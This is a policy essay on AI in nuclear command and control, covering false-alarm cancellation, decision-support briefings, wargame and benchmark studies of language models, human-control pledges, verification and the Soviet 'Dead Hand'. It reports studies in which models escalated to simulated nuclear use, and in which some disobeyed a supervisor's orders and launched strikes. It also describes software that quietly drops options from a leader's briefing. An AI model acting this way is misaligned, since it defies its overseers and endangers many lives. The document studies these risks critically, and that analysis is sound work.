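Within hours of its false missile alert, Hawaii's emergency management agency had a command that could withdraw an alert in seconds, and later that month it added an all-clear message to the menu. To have a similar procedure for nuclear warnings, planners would have to decide in advance who can declare a warning false, what evidence is enough, and how to notify everyone who has started to act on it, including bomber crews and allied governments. If no launch order has gone out, such a procedure can only help, provided that staff can tell a genuine cancellation from a forged one.

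Cancelling an order that crews have already received is harder. An adversary who could forge a cancellation could stop a valid launch, so crews would have to authenticate cancellations as strictly as launch orders. They would also need to keep listening for a cancellation until they turned their keys. Requiring them to pause and check for one would make it more likely to arrive in time, but in a real attack, incoming warheads could destroy missiles during the pause.

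Crews would have to practise cancellations as well as launches, on a separate network so that a drill could not set off a false alarm, as one in Hawaii did. The drills should include cases in which the cancellation arrives late, conflicts with the display or comes from a junior officer, because a crew that has practised only straightforward cancellations may hesitate over a real one.

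## When software proposes the response

A president who correctly believes a warning can still lose control of the response. Once officers are sure missiles are on the way, someone has to choose the facts for the briefing, assemble the options, estimate their consequences and match weapons to targets. If software does most of this work, the president still makes the final choice, but only among the options the software proposed.

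People already choose which response options go on the menu in the president's briefcase, and the menu doesn't show the ones they rejected. But that menu changes slowly, so lawyers, officials and other planners can study it before a crisis, which nobody can do with a menu that software assembles during an attack.

### Options, estimates and moving targets

Saltini and colleagues write that command centres such as NORAD's already have decision-support software that quickly presents options and their consequences. Such tools typically include contingency plans and simulations that let a commander test hypothetical scenarios. With AI, later versions might recommend a course of action within moments.

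Adaptive targeting means updating and reordering a list of targets as new intelligence arrives. A program would compare satellite images and other reports with a database of known targets, rank the targets by threat, importance and position, and perhaps reassign weapons among them. Saltini and colleagues write in one passage that the program adjusts the priorities automatically, and in another that officers review and approve the changes before anyone acts on them. Both could be true if the program reorders the list constantly and officers approve the final version, but the program would then determine which targets they look at first. Much of the account is inferred from open sources, and the use of AI to reorder nuclear targets remains a prospect.

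Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

### One briefing, step by step

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a conventional war, and satellites and radar both show that one has fired four missiles at a radar station in the other. The warning is true, and the president of the country under attack has about eight minutes to respond. No public source describes a single AI system that performs all of these steps.

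The software first reduces 300 recent reports to one page. It leaves out an intercepted message suggesting that the missiles carry conventional warheads, because it gives little weight to a single unconfirmed source. Only the analyst who handled the message is likely to notice the omission, and that analyst is probably not on the call.

Next, the software searches a library of plans, scores each by how many enemy missiles it would destroy, and displays the best three, all of which are nuclear strikes. Waiting to see whether the incoming warheads are nuclear would destroy no enemy missiles, so it scores zero and is not displayed. An adviser might well notice that waiting is missing, because everyone knows it is possible, but would find it harder to notice a missing option that few people know about, such as a conventional strike on the same launchers. Weiner's survey experiment suggests that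 leaving out the choice not to launch could change the decision.

Each option comes with three estimates, such as an 85% chance of destroying the launchers, 20,000 deaths, and a 10% chance of all-out nuclear war. Engineers can derive the first largely from weapons tests. The second comes from population maps and models of blast and fallout, and has a wide margin of error. The third has no comparable data behind it, because no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, yet on the screen it looks as reliable as the other two.

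The software's ranking of the options may depend on its least reliable estimate. Suppose that an all-out war would kill 60 million of the president's own people if the president waits, and 50 million after a strike, because the enemy would have fewer missiles left. If the software estimates the chance of such a war at 15% after waiting and 10% after a strike, the expected deaths are 9 million and 5 million, and striking looks better. If the chance after a strike is really 20%, the expected deaths from striking rise to 10 million, and waiting is better. Waiting becomes the better option once the chance of war after a strike exceeds 18%, and no evidence available to the software could reliably distinguish 10% from 20%. The display would be less misleading if it showed this threshold, so that the president and advisers could debate whether the real chance is above or below it.

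The president chooses a strike on six mobile launchers in open country. Over the next few minutes, satellites show that one has moved to the edge of a town, and the software updates the target coordinates. An officer has to approve the change but has only seconds to do so. The option still has the same name, although it would now kill far more people than the president was told, and no lawyer has reviewed the new target. But without the update, a warhead would hit empty ground. A rule could send any change that greatly raises the expected deaths back to the president, but this would use up some of the remaining time.

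### Language models in the leader's chair

Researchers have run several simulations to test how language models behave in international crises. In most of them, the models play the leaders rather than advising human ones.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as agents running eight invented nations. All five escalated, even from a neutral start, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common, and that violent or nuclear escalation appeared only as rare outliers in most of the models. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could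 be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario.

Those models are now obsolete. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also summarises, tested 12 newer ones and found that they could take catastrophic actions without being told to. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

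Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war. The actions were described in words, and Payne gave each one a numerical score that the models could not see. At nuclear levels, a random accident sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

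| Model (14 sides played by each) | Reached or passed limited nuclear use | Reached or passed a threat against cities | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure is probably somewhat too high. The scale ranks threats to destroy cities above limited nuclear strikes, so a side that made such a threat without firing a weapon would apparently count as having passed the level for tactical use. In the main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars to the random accidents, but some footnotes describe them as the model's choice. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once.

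No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The models sometimes reduced their violence, and in about 7% of choices they returned their forces to where they had been before the crisis. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

For decisions about an incoming attack, the results on deadlines matter most. GPT-5.2 escalated past the level for limited nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and on all eight it played with one. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even in so few games. But Payne used different scenarios for the two conditions, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. In one deadline scenario, for example, the prompt said that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action.

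The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models didn't see the numbers, but they saw how territory changed after each turn. A model simply trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate rather than concede.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

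*Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (League and Dawson, 2026) was nearly a failed replication. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

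League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models. They do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objectives and the type of move separately.

Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings that models never learn from. This explanation is plausible,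 but Panda and Reddie do not test it. They also stress that games between models provide data about models, not human leaders.

Both explanations should worry anyone building a briefing tool, because the tool would need an objective, such as protecting the missiles or limiting deaths, and would work to a deadline in a crisis. If objectives drive escalation, someone who writes a line of the tool's instructions in peacetime could influence the advice a president receives years later.

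### Language models as advisers

In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action, which is closer to the role models might have in a real command centre. The models were given 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

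Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. No humans answered the same questions, so it is unknown whether experts would have recommended nuclear threats more or less often.

Jensen and colleagues found nuclear use in under 2% of single answers, while Payne found it in 95% of whole games. The different units explain part of the gap. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, so if a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently at each choice, about 47% of games that long would include it at least once. Differences in the opponents, objectives, scoring or models could account for the rest.

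The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw only one answer could not tell. Staff could run the question several times and display the split, which might take only seconds. However, agreement would not show that the advice was good, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

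The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different doctrines and some differences in advice may be appropriate. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by four to eight percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other five.

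Two other findings suggest that a model's caution can depend on superficial details. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike* (2026) reports that some models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but will choose a move when the same decision is part of an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A safety test in one format or language may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in another.

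This sensitivity can also be useful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that users could bring the models' recommendations into line with their own aims through simple interventions, and concluded that earlier studies had made the models seem more inherently dangerous than they are. But a user who wanted a more aggressive recommendation could presumably get one in the same way.

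A list of proposed responses can also omit a useful option. The benchmark's list, for example, had no option to ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Most of their alternatives combined or qualified the listed options, so the original list did not badly distort the results. In a real briefing, though, a request for more information might be the best response.

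### What people do with the advice

A model's recommendation matters only if somebody follows it, and the best recent evidence on whether people do comes from conventional targeting. In two experiments, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to a close replica of an AI system that the military uses to help select targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The study did not find the automation bias that many people expect. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion.

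The study's participants were the kind of people who would use such a system, an advantage over experiments with students. But the result is only partly reassuring for nuclear command, because distrust of a machine's advice is a safeguard only when that advice is worse than the person's own judgement. In targeting, someone who distrusts a recommendation to strike will tend to hold back. If software advised a president to wait for more evidence, the same distrust could lead the president to launch.

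A person can also reject the recommendation and still rely on the rest of the briefing. A president who dismisses the top-ranked strike may choose the second, using the software's estimates and selection of facts. Researchers who record only whether people accept the recommendation would count this as independence. In a better experiment, they would secretly remove a good option or change an estimate, then check whether anyone noticed.

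Researchers already have a suitable design for comparing roles for AI. The VCU Wilder School reports that Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large crisis simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, AI as decision support, or AI with authority to act. A nuclear version would add a deadline, a menu of strikes and planted omissions. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach argues that wargames suit this kind of question because players face the consequences of their decisions over several turns, under pressure and with incomplete information.

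### The case for AI in planning

Some analysts think these risks should not keep AI out of nuclear planning. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

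New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that more AI decision support could be good even in a crisis, and argues that it should be compared with the process a president would go through today. That is a fair point, since the current menu of options can also omit a good one, and an adviser's guess about the enemy's reaction rests on no better data than a program's. But people on the call can ask an adviser what the guess is based on, and may know that adviser's habits. The software's assumptions would have to be at least as easy to question.

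In peacetime, planners have months to question what a model proposes. They could ask it to play the adversary, list overlooked reactions to a limited strike, or identify the assumption that a plan most depends on. Panda and Reddie, who are sceptical of games between models, support several such uses, including help with writing scenarios and analysing human players' discussions afterwards. *Playing the Adversary*, a report by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russia in a hypothetical Arctic crisis.

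Planners can use a model's ideas more safely than its probabilities. If a model suggests that an enemy might respond to a strike by attacking satellites, planners can judge the suggestion on its merits and discard it if it makes no sense. But if the model puts the chance of that response at 30%, they have nothing to check the number against.

Running a model many times does not remove its biases, because every run shares them. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) worry that if a pre-emptive strike comes out best in six of ten simulations, planners will use that figure in a real crisis. They offer no evidence that this has happened, but the figure would be misleading. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, for instance, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game, so a planner who counted those runs would have concluded that the invasion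 was inevitable.

The Pentagon is likely to adopt AI for planning first. An interview in War on the Rocks describes nuclear operations as taking "a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Peacetime planning gives people more time to catch mistakes, but its results can still reach a president in a crisis. An option that planners developed with a model's help may appear on the president's menu years later, next to an estimate whose origin nobody on the call remembers. Planners could guard against this by recording how they arrived at each estimate and marking on the menu the ones that nobody has been able to test.

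## Promises of human control, and the pressures against them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly stated that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea. None of the statements is a treaty, and they cover different parts of the chain from sensor to launch.

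### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that humans would stay in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Two months earlier, in its defence AI strategy, Britain had promised only "human political control" of its weapons.

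The Biden administration repeated the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, and the Trump administration has kept it. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the United States promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". That could broaden the promise, since nobody has to decide which actions are critical, or weaken it, since one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it.

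The best-known statement came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, when both endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a change for China, which had previously refused to commit itself, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. But the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 added that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. That addresses a machine that acts without permission, but not one that gives misleading information to the person who grants permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has done anything to carry out the 2024 statement.

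In the United States, the promise also has a basis in law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that the military's use of AI should not weaken the existing principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. Congress wrote this as a statement of policy, using the word "should". The clause on human action covers only the execution of an order, so a missile crew turning its keys would satisfy it.

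India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan has also backed the principle. In 2024, Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France endorsed the outcome text of a summit on military AI in Seoul, which used the broad "informing and executing" wording. The United States and China declined to join the declaration at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

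### What Russia has and has not said

In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference was more specific about nuclear weapons. It stated that the president decides whether to use them, that human judgement plays a decisive role, and that technological progress will not change this. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter post on the report, welcomed this as the first such statement from Russia that its author knew of. The statement is Russia's assurance about its own practice, and it doesn't mention what happens before the president decides. "Decisive role" could also describe almost any arrangement in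 which a person makes the final decision. A few weeks later, Russia opposed similar language in the conference's final document.

### The UN resolution and the failed conference

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a Mexico-sponsored resolution on AI in nuclear command. Its main request, quoted in Kimball (2026), *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, is that nuclear-weapon states publish policies under which command systems that use AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should also put these commitments into practice. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is a non-binding recommendation.

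The newsletter Strategic Simplicity reports that the resolution passed despite opposition from Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states, but it does not separate votes against from abstentions. If this is right, the United States, Britain and France opposed a text that closely resembles their own 2022 pledge. They may have done so because it included a request to publish how the pledge works in practice, which none of them had offered to do.

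Supporters tried again at the NPT conference in New York in April and May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those who backed some version of a passage on human control. Russia objected that it was unnecessary. The fourth revision of the draft no longer contained it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A passage on interference with command and control had also been removed. The draft still included a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

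It is unclear how far the other nuclear powers shared Russia's objection. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe all five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments, but do not mention the one on AI. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. This may be true of Russia, but it is too broad a claim, because the United States repeated its own pledge that same month.

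The deletion had no legal effect. The conference closed on 22 May without adopting a final document, mainly because of a dispute over a sentence on Iran.

### Four questions for each text

A promise of human control would protect against the failures described in earlier sections if it covered warning and advice as well as launch, required that people have time to judge and evidence from outside the machine, and let someone check compliance. The texts of these promises differ mostly in what they cover.

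| Text | Standing | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and US paper, August 2022 | Political pledge | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | US law, as a statement of policy | Execution of the president's decisions |
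| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | National policy | Relevant weapons systems |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Recommendation | Nuclear command systems that use AI |
| Russian report, 2026 | Assurance about its own practice | The "field of nuclear weapons" |
| US report, 2026 | Political pledge | Informing and executing the president's decisions |

The 2022 paper and the US report clearly cover warning and advice because they include the word "informing". The UN resolution probably does too, but that depends on what a state counts as part of nuclear command. Su and colleagues note that the American definition includes monitoring, planning and decision-making, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The same wording could therefore apply to a warning satellite in one country but not in the other.

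None of the texts requires a minimum time for judgement or evidence from a separate source, and none gives outsiders a way to check compliance. The UN resolution comes closest to allowing such checks, since other governments could at least ask about a published policy.

Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data, mistakes sunlight on cloud for an attack, and reports the attack with 99% confidence. An officer approves the alert after ten seconds. The president hears one briefing, has two minutes to decide and orders a launch, and the crews turn their keys. Because a person acted at every step, no text in the table clearly rules this sequence out.

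The gap matters more as the use of AI grows. Kimball quotes a March 2026 statement to Congress in which Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. The Pentagon decides how much of that work counts as "informing" the president.

### Why outsiders can hardly check the software

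Older arms control agreements dealt with objects that inspectors could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Kimball proposes a freeze on missile launchers partly because each side can check compliance from a distance with its own intelligence.

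Satellites cannot photograph a warning program, so an inspector would need access to the command centre and probably to the code, the training data and the operating records. The same access would reveal to an adversary which kinds of attack the system recognises badly, so the host has a good reason to refuse inspection even if it is keeping its promise.

Even if a state agreed to inspection, inspectors could read every number in a machine-learning program without being able to predict what it would do in an attack. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer such programs into parts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

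The host could also change the software after the inspectors left. Cryptography could partly address this with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that is computed from a program and changes if anyone alters the program. Two countries could use the fingerprint to confirm that a program was still the one they had discussed, without exchanging the program itself. But somebody would have to compute the fingerprint on the machine in use, and a host that wanted to cheat could show inspectors a different machine.

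Real human control depends in large part on conditions outside the software, including whether officers see the separate sensor reports, how much time they have, and what happens to those who object. An inspector could not learn these things even from a perfect copy of the program.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests monitoring the computing power that militaries use for AI, as a rough measure of what their systems can do. This might work for very large models, but it would not help with a warning classifier that combines a few dozen measurements, because an ordinary computer can run one.

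The same paper compares military AI to biological weapons, which a 1972 convention bans. States have never agreed on a way to verify the ban, because the research has civilian uses, many private laboratories can do it, and the knowledge has spread around the world. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. The precedent suggests that states can agree on a norm they cannot verify, but should not rely on it when breaking it would bring a large advantage.

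A country can check its own promise of human control more easily than a foreign government can. Congress's auditors examined NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which shows that officials with security clearances can inspect a secret warning system without revealing it to an adversary. Congress could ask its auditors to report each year on whether the Pentagon is keeping its pledge. A foreign government might not believe the reports, but American legislators would at least learn whether the pledge had changed anything.

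### Perimeter and the "dead hand"

A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to want less human control, because a machine could guarantee retaliation after they were dead. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, outline how it worked:

1. Somebody switched the system on.
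2. Sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The detection, the check on the link and the transfer of authority were automatic, but the launch itself was left to the officer.

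Perimeter could be triggered only after an explosion, so a faulty chip or sunlight reflecting off clouds could not have set it off. A leader who trusted it also had less need to launch on an unconfirmed warning. In the earlier illustrative calculation, if the chance of losing the ability to retaliate by waiting falls from 50% to 1%, the probability of attack needed to justify launching rises from 67% to 99%.

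The officer in the bunker, however, had little information to act on. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident and the blast had cut the link to Moscow, the sensors and the silence would both have pointed to an attack, and the officer would have had no superior to ask. Yet a system like this would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a human would decide whether to launch.

In 2019 the American scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US version of the Soviet Dead Hand in their article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones were leaving too little time to respond. A first strike might destroy the command system before a president could act, and an enemy who believed this might be tempted to launch one. To preserve deterrence, they wrote, the United States might need "an automated strategic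 response system based on artificial intelligence".

They had identified a real problem, since a submarine-launched missile can arrive before a president has finished being briefed, but few specialists accept their solution. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many good uses for AI in nuclear deterrence, rejected this line of thinking in 2021, writing that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". Critics whose arguments Schwartz and Horowitz review point to the shortage of data on nuclear war and to the record of automated systems in other fields, such as the flight-control software that contributed to fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

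The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Analysts fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its output contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

Hacking is another danger. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran wargames in which some groups of officers, officials and academics could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

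The proposal also does not specify what would trigger the response. A system that reacted to warning data would be exposed to false alarms like those described earlier, without the officers who caught them. One that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would avoid most of those errors, but the time pressure that Lowther and McGiffin describe would then no longer be a reason to use AI. The remaining task would be to keep a successor alive and in touch with the submarines, which better communications could do without giving a machine any authority.

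### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, since carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used either. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO using them.

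The first experiment had 800 members of the public and the second had about 1,060. Each person saw one form of the explicit threat. For the second experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The third used the same milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who each saw both forms in random order.

Explicit threats worked better than a vague one. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The extra effect of automation was much less consistent.

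| Automated compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO defies the threat | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

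According to the theory, people give in to an automated threat because they find it more believable. Only the first experiment, which had the strongest wording, found that people were both more likely to believe the automated threat and less willing to defy it. The MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable. The second group from the public found it more believable but was not clearly less willing to defy it.

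Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Either could be true, but they proposed these explanations after seeing the results. The evidence from MPs is also weak. Their willingness to defy the threat differed by 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. The test appears to be one-sided, which is defensible because they had registered the prediction in advance, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

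The scenario also removed a doubt that would matter in a real crisis by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. An actual opponent would have to wonder whether the machine existed and whether somebody could still switch it off. The experiments tested a threat made to protect a conquest, so they provide no evidence on whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack.

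Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. Their results suggest that some leaders might be tempted by them, but the temptation looks modest because the findings were weak among MPs, the people closest to real decisions.

A government that automates its weapons to frighten others has to reveal the automation, which would openly break any promise of human control. A government that automates them to save time or guarantee retaliation can keep this secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter during the Cold War, so a violation would be harder to detect. A state could also drift into this kind of violation through a series of small software upgrades, without ever deciding to break its promise.

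### Making the promise operational

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". He wants "firebreaks" in command systems, which would prevent any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Software used for warning would have no physical connection to the launch system, and militaries would not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a conflict.

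A physical gap would stop a program from launching anything by itself. It would not help if a false warning convinced the president, because people would relay the mistaken launch order across the gap. The ban on AI in targeting is more controversial. It would prevent some of the problems with software that updates targets during a crisis, but planners could reply that striking outdated coordinates also kills people for no purpose.

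#### Rules for each function

Su and colleagues point out that states agree on the need for human control but have not defined which actions it applies to. One way to define them is to assess the risks of each function separately, such as filtering sensor data, judging an attack, summarising intelligence and preparing options. A program that discards routine clutter needs different safeguards from one that estimates the likelihood of an attack for a president.

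A rule for judging attacks might require an officer to see each sensor's own report before the president hears a combined assessment. That single sentence would cover both warning and independent evidence, and an auditor with a security clearance could check compliance by watching an exercise. Similar rules could cover operator training. A government can write these rules without negotiating with anyone or disclosing its software, which makes this the most practical of the proposals.

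Publishing such rules could help an attacker. If a country announced that its officers always take at least three minutes to judge a warning, an enemy could plan for that delay. The government could instead announce that a minimum exists but keep the figure secret. This would reduce outside scrutiny, but the government's own auditors could still check the warning centres against the figure.

#### Shared definitions

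Shared definitions of "human control" and "nuclear command" would help governments tell when they were promising different things, but Russia rejects several of the terms, and years of UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons have not settled what they mean. The nuclear powers could make faster progress by discussing specific situations. For example, each could say whether an officer must be able to stop an alert before bombers take off. Their answers would show where they disagree without anyone having to define "meaningful" human control.

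#### Crisis links and launch notices

A direct line lets one government ask another about a suspicious launch, and advance notice of a test can keep a launch from seeming suspicious. Neither requires verifying software, because the other side can compare each notice with what its sensors detect. The United States and Russia still notify each other of ballistic missile launches, as do India and Pakistan.

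According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has proposed that all five NPT nuclear powers notify each other of missile launches and share a crisis communication system, but the five have not agreed to this. China reportedly gave Washington little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026. Notices also have to reach radar operators, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

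Governments usually clear up a dangerous accident by explaining what went wrong and why it will not happen again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* relays the concern that a state may be unable to explain an accident convincingly if it was caused by an AI program whose behaviour the state's own engineers don't understand. A state that had already described its safeguards to the other side would be more likely to be believed.

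#### Exchanges on testing

States could also discuss how they test warning software. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that the two presidents start with an easier step, sharing their views of how AI could cause nuclear escalation. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of government experts what AI they use in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks.

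Secrecy is a strong reason not to share test results, since a list of a program's failures is also a list of ways to fool it, but it is a much weaker reason not to share testing methods. American engineers would lose little by explaining to their Russian or Chinese counterparts how they check that a test message cannot enter the live system, or how they measure confidence on unfamiliar data. They might gain a lot, because a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could kill Americans. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together in Colorado, in case the Y2K computer bug caused a false alarm.

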